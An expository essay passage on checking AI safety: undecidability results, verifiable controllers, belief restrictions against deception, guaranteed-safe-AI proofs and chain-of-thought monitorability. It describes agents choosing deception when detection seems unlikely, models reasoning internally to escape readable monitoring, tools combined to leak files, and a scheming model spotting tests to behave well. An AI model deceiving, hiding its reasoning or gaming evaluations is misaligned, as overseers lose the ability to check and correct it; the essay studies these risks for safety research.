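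A scaffold can make up for what a model hasn't learned. A model that has never learned to evaluate deeply nested formulas can translate one into a line of Python and run it, so it only has to learn the translation. A limit on what the model learns is therefore a poor guide to what the whole system can do. It would also be a weak safeguard, because a model that fails on unusually long inputs can still do harm with ordinary ones.

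### Why unrestricted systems are hard to check

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program eventually halts. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have it and others lack it. By *Rice's theorem*, no single test can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

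Suppose, for instance, that a test could tell whether any given program ever outputs the word "launch". To find out whether some program P halts, we could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then outputs "launch". The new program outputs "launch" if and only if P halts. The test would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

The theorem rules out a single test that works for all programs, but we can still prove what some particular programs will never do. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will never output "launch". Developers can also use a test that sometimes answers "don't know" and refuse to run any program that gets this answer, though they will then reject some safe programs.

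Similar problems arise for some transformers even without a scaffold. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that no procedure can always decide whether a given transformer that spreads its attention evenly accepts at least one string. Nor can any procedure always decide whether two such transformers agree on every string. This matters for training because two different rules may agree on all short strings. For transformers in general, no program can calculate how long the training examples must be to guarantee that a learner has the right rule. A program can calculate such a length for the much weaker class that Li and Cotterell described, but the bound is exponential.

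### A controller with 20 states

A narrow machine can be far easier to check. Suppose the controller of a lift has 20 states and five possible inputs, such as a button press or a signal that the lift has reached a floor. In one dangerous state, the lift is moving with its doors open. To check the controller, we mark its starting state, follow each of the five inputs from there, and mark every state we reach. We then do the same once for each newly marked state, so we follow at most 20 × 5 = 100 transitions. If the dangerous state is still unmarked at the end, no sequence of inputs of any length can lead to it.

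If the controller also has two counters that can each hold a number from 0 to 999, it can be in 20 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 20 million situations, with 100 million transitions between them. A computer can still follow them all.

The situation changes if the counters have no upper limit and the controller can add one, subtract one and test for zero. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky proved that a machine with two such counters can simulate any Turing machine. Roughly, we treat the tape on each side of the head as a binary number, so that moving the head doubles one number and halves the other. One counter stores both numbers, plus a third for intermediate results, as the exponents in 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ, and the other counter helps with the arithmetic. Therefore no procedure can decide, for every controller with two unbounded counters, whether it ever reaches its dangerous state.

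A particular controller with unbounded counters may still be easy to prove safe, for example if it always checks that the lift has stopped before opening the doors and always closes them before the lift moves.

Real computers have limited memory, so the question is decidable, and in theory we could check any of them by following every transition. But a single kilobyte of notes has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so an exhaustive check is hopeless for a scaffold with ordinary storage.

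### Machines that always halt

Some safety proposals accept less expressive power in exchange for easier checking. One is to build AI systems only from machines that are certain to halt. A programming language can guarantee this if it allows only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start.

We would then know that such a system always stops, and we could find out what it does with a given input by running it to the end in isolation. The loss of capability need not be large, because a generous limit on the number of steps leaves room for most of the things people use computers for. Some loss is unavoidable, though, because no language of this kind can express every program that always halts. If we number its programs, "run program *n* on the number *n* and add one" always halts but differs from all of them.

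Halting has little to do with safety, since a program can empty a bank account and then stop. The restriction also doesn't let us check behaviour on all possible inputs. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run some other program P for *n* steps, and output "launch" if P has finished by then. This program halts on every input, but it outputs "launch" for some *n* if and only if P halts, so no general test can decide whether such a program will ever output "launch". Limiting the size of the inputs makes the question decidable, though there may still be far too many inputs to try.

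### Making unsafe beliefs unrepresentable

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, propose restricting what an agent can believe. In their main example, an agent chooses between honesty and deception. Honesty earns 10 points, while deception earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it is detected. If the agent believes the probability of detection is *p*, it expects 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p points from deception. This is less than the 10 points from honesty when *p* is above 0.45.

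An agent that can freely revise its estimate of the risk might start out cautious, get away with a few lies and conclude that the risk is small. Xu and colleagues would instead design the agent so that it cannot represent any estimate below 0.45. It would then never find deception worthwhile, whatever its experience. They suggest that this could be done with a separate risk-assessment module whose output has a fixed minimum.

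If this worked, it would be a very good argument for restrictions. An agent trained by reward to prefer honesty might lose that preference in new circumstances, whereas the restricted agent would have no belief that could lead it to deceive. This would also be easy to check, since we would only have to compare the lowest possible estimate with 0.45.

Xu and colleagues generalise this into a definition of safety. We list every action an agent could take, then remove any that no belief would justify, given what the agent could learn from the actions still on the list. We repeat this until the list stops shrinking. The system is safe if the final list contains no unsafe action.

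Their experiments do not test the proposed design, however, because they used system prompts, which do not stop a model from representing other beliefs. The prompts told six language models to act as if the probability of detection was at most 0.1 (overconfident), at least 0.9 (pessimistic), or between 0.1 and 0.6. Models with the pessimistic prompt almost never chose deception, while those with the overconfident prompt almost always did, even when detection was nearly certain. The results show that these models continued to follow their instructions despite the evidence, not that they were unable to believe anything else.

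The restriction also works by making the agent wrong about the world. The pessimistic models avoided the risky action even when its true risk was zero. An agent that cannot believe any detection rate is below 0.9 would be useless for assessing burglar alarms. Restricting only its beliefs about its own deception would reduce its usefulness less. That would require finding where the network represents those beliefs and preventing the agent from reaching the same estimate another way, such as by reasoning in text or asking another model.

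Even a fixed minimum may not be enough, because the threshold depends on the stakes. If successful deception earned 10,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.45 to about 0.99. An agent whose lowest possible estimate was 0.9 could then expect 910 points from deception and only 10 from honesty.

The method can show that an agent will avoid the actions on a list, but people must also decide which actions are unsafe and belong on it. Xu and colleagues define the unsafe set as the actions "deemed unsafe" and give sycophancy, hallucination and strategic deception as examples. But whether a statement is a hallucination depends on facts outside the agent, and the same compliment can be sycophantic or sincere.

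### Proofs about a whole system

*Guaranteed safe AI*, an approach that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, requires a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in that model. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the developers need a proof only for the system they want to use. They could even let an untrusted AI search for the proof, since checking a finished proof is mechanical.

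The approach suits the lift very well. "Never move with the doors open" is a clear specification, and following the 100 transitions proves that the model of the lift meets it. But the proof doesn't cover the real lift, where a door sensor can stick. Xu and colleagues make the general objection that a system may pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the model of the world is wrong. They also object that the proof covers fixed behaviour, while an agent that keeps learning may settle into different behaviour.

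For a general assistant, the specification is harder to write. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice, and a strict verifier would block every answer without a proof, including most of the useful ones. The approach therefore seems most promising for narrow systems, or for narrow properties of broad ones, such as which files an agent can delete.

A system can cause harm even if each of its parts has been proven safe on its own. Suppose that one tool can only read private files and another can only send messages. Neither tool can leak a file by itself, but a scaffold that passes the first tool's output to the second can.

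Combining parts can even make a system impossible to check in general. A procedure exists for checking any controller with one unbounded counter, but two such controllers that exchange signals can act as a single machine with two counters, for which no general procedure exists. Combinations of finite controllers remain checkable, but the work grows quickly with the number of controllers. Ten controllers with 20 states each have 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, joint states. Developers can reduce the work by limiting what the parts may pass to one another, but then the scaffold has to enforce those limits.

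### Reasoning in readable text

A limit on a model could also help if it forced the model to write out difficult reasoning. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes the next word. Longer reasoning has to pass through text, as in the Turing machine simulation, and people or other programs can read that text. On this view, we can let the scaffold make the system as capable as we like, as long as the model itself stays limited. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at several AI companies, presents monitoring this text as a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile.

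*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) makes the idea measurable. A model's *opaque serial depth* is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation it can carry out without passing through something readable. Ideally, a system would have a high total depth and a low opaque depth.

A model's opaque serial depth depends on which of its intermediate steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma is a language model that refines a stretch of text over many passes instead of writing one word at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable model if people cannot interpret what it carries from one pass to the next, but only 1.1 times if they can.

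*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of opaque serial depth that developers can calculate from a model's design and planned use before training. Among models with published weights, this depth mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

Models have nevertheless become much better at reasoning without text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

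In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve would take about six.

Ordinary progress in training seems to explain part of this. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and cites a report that GPT-6 Astra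 is a looped transformer. Such a network reuses its layers several times before it outputs anything, which adds steps that nobody can read. If the report is right, greater depth may partly explain the jump from six minutes to 40.

Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can make models better at controlling what their chain of thought contains. They expect monitoring models through their reasoning to become harder as the models become more intelligent.

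The hope that hard problems would force models to write down their reasoning assumed that models were close to the limit of what they could do in a single pass. But transformers often fail to learn things they can represent, so better training can improve their hidden reasoning without adding layers. A fixed depth still rules out very long hidden computations. It offers less protection when the harmful part of the reasoning is short, and a scheming model might need only a few steps to recognise a test and decide to behave well.
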